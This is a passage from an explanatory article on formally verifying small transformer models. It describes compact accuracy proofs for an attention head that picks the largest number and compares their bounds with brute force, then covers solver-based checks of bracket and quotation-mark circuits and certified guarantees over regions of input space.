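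The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 49, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, so lists made up entirely of such numbers are an obvious place to look for errors, but only about one list in 7,000 is like this.

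The brute-force proof runs each model on all 16.8 million lists. A shorter proof needs only lists with at most three different numbers. In the list 30 45 60 12, for example, this proof treats the last number separately because the model gives its answer at that position. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model answers correctly on simpler lists such as 30 30 60 12 and 45 45 60 12, in every order of the first three numbers, it must also be correct on the mixed list. The computation needed for this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while brute force on four numbers grows with the fifth power.

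Even shorter proofs calculate the worst case for different parts of the model separately and add the results, instead of checking every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that gives the unexplained parts of the model the most harmful values they could take, whereas resample ablation uses random values.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
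|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic, with averaging | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, but it guarantees only that the error rate is below 4.7%, and the actual rate is 0.08%. For an average model, it leaves about 790,000 lists without a guarantee. Every list that the model gets wrong must be among them, so a user could run the model on only those lists and get the exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the forward passes that brute force needs. A gradient search could also start from these lists.

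The averaging step in the table reduces the error from minimizing parts of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, while another contributes 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. Moving the second part's average contribution at each value of y into the first calculation gives the correct minimum of 10.

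Small errors in the explanation are harder to handle. A proof that ignores 100 contributions of up to 0.1 each must allow for a total error of 10, even though the total will usually be about 1 if their signs are random. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several of the head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

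A loose bound is therefore weak evidence that a model makes many errors, and stronger evidence that the explanation describes the model poorly. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores more closely matched the simplified description. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the tightness of bounds to compare explanations of models that combine elements of a mathematical group. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, and the bounds were close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the models.

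Researchers have written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that proof and verification methods for circuits still work only on small models.

### Automatic solvers

A solver can do part of this work automatically. The user writes the model and the rule as logical and arithmetic constraints and asks whether any permitted input breaks the rule. The solver may return such an input, prove that none exists, or fail to decide. Lee and colleagues used a solver to look for errors in their programs and accepted a counterexample only after running the extracted program on it.

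That check matters because two versions of a model can behave so differently that a proof about one doesn't show how the other behaves. One addition model got 90.50% of answers right while its internal choices were still continuous, but the program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16% right.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver on circuits from a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. The two tasks are choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. Each has only 128 inputs, so enumeration was enough to check whether the circuits' answers were right. The solver also showed that every connection in a circuit affects the answer on at least one input, and that small changes to the final residual vector cannot change the answer.

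When there is no final normalisation, a short formula gives the size of the change that an answer can withstand. If the correct answer leads by a margin m and the two answers have unembedding vectors u and w, the answer stays the same as long as no coordinate of the residual vector changes by as much as

m / ‖u − w‖₁,

where ‖u − w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. With a margin of 0.5 and a sum of 20, this limit is 0.025.

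Somani retrained the model with the same design, which included a normalisation step. The proof about small changes was then inconclusive for half of the inputs, although no test found an error. Like a failed search, a failed proof leaves open whether an error exists. The proof succeeded for a version of the model without normalisation.

In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, sparse circuits for the same two tasks kept failing on a few new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later circuit was right on 255 of 256. The only bracket circuit that passed all its new prompts included all 144 attention heads. A quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections was wrong on one of 512 prompts.

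Somani therefore built a circuit that was easier to verify, replacing a head's learned attention pattern with a short program and retraining only that head's value and output weights. The resulting three-connection circuit passed every check on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds, but the solver also found a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The guarantee covers only the circuit, and the full model may use other routes. Before the final retraining, the full model was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with two heads disabled, including the one in the final circuit.

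Some methods give guarantees for a continuous region around an input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the model throughout such a region, but its experiments use vision models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention mechanisms in transformers, allowing bounded changes to the vectors after the embedding step.

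A guarantee over a region is useful for a token search only if the region is large enough to contain other tokens' embeddings. In the earlier three-token example, the closest other embedding to a is 1.41 away. A guarantee for every point within 0.5 of a would cover infinitely many vectors but neither of the other two tokens, so it could not rule out an error after a single swap.
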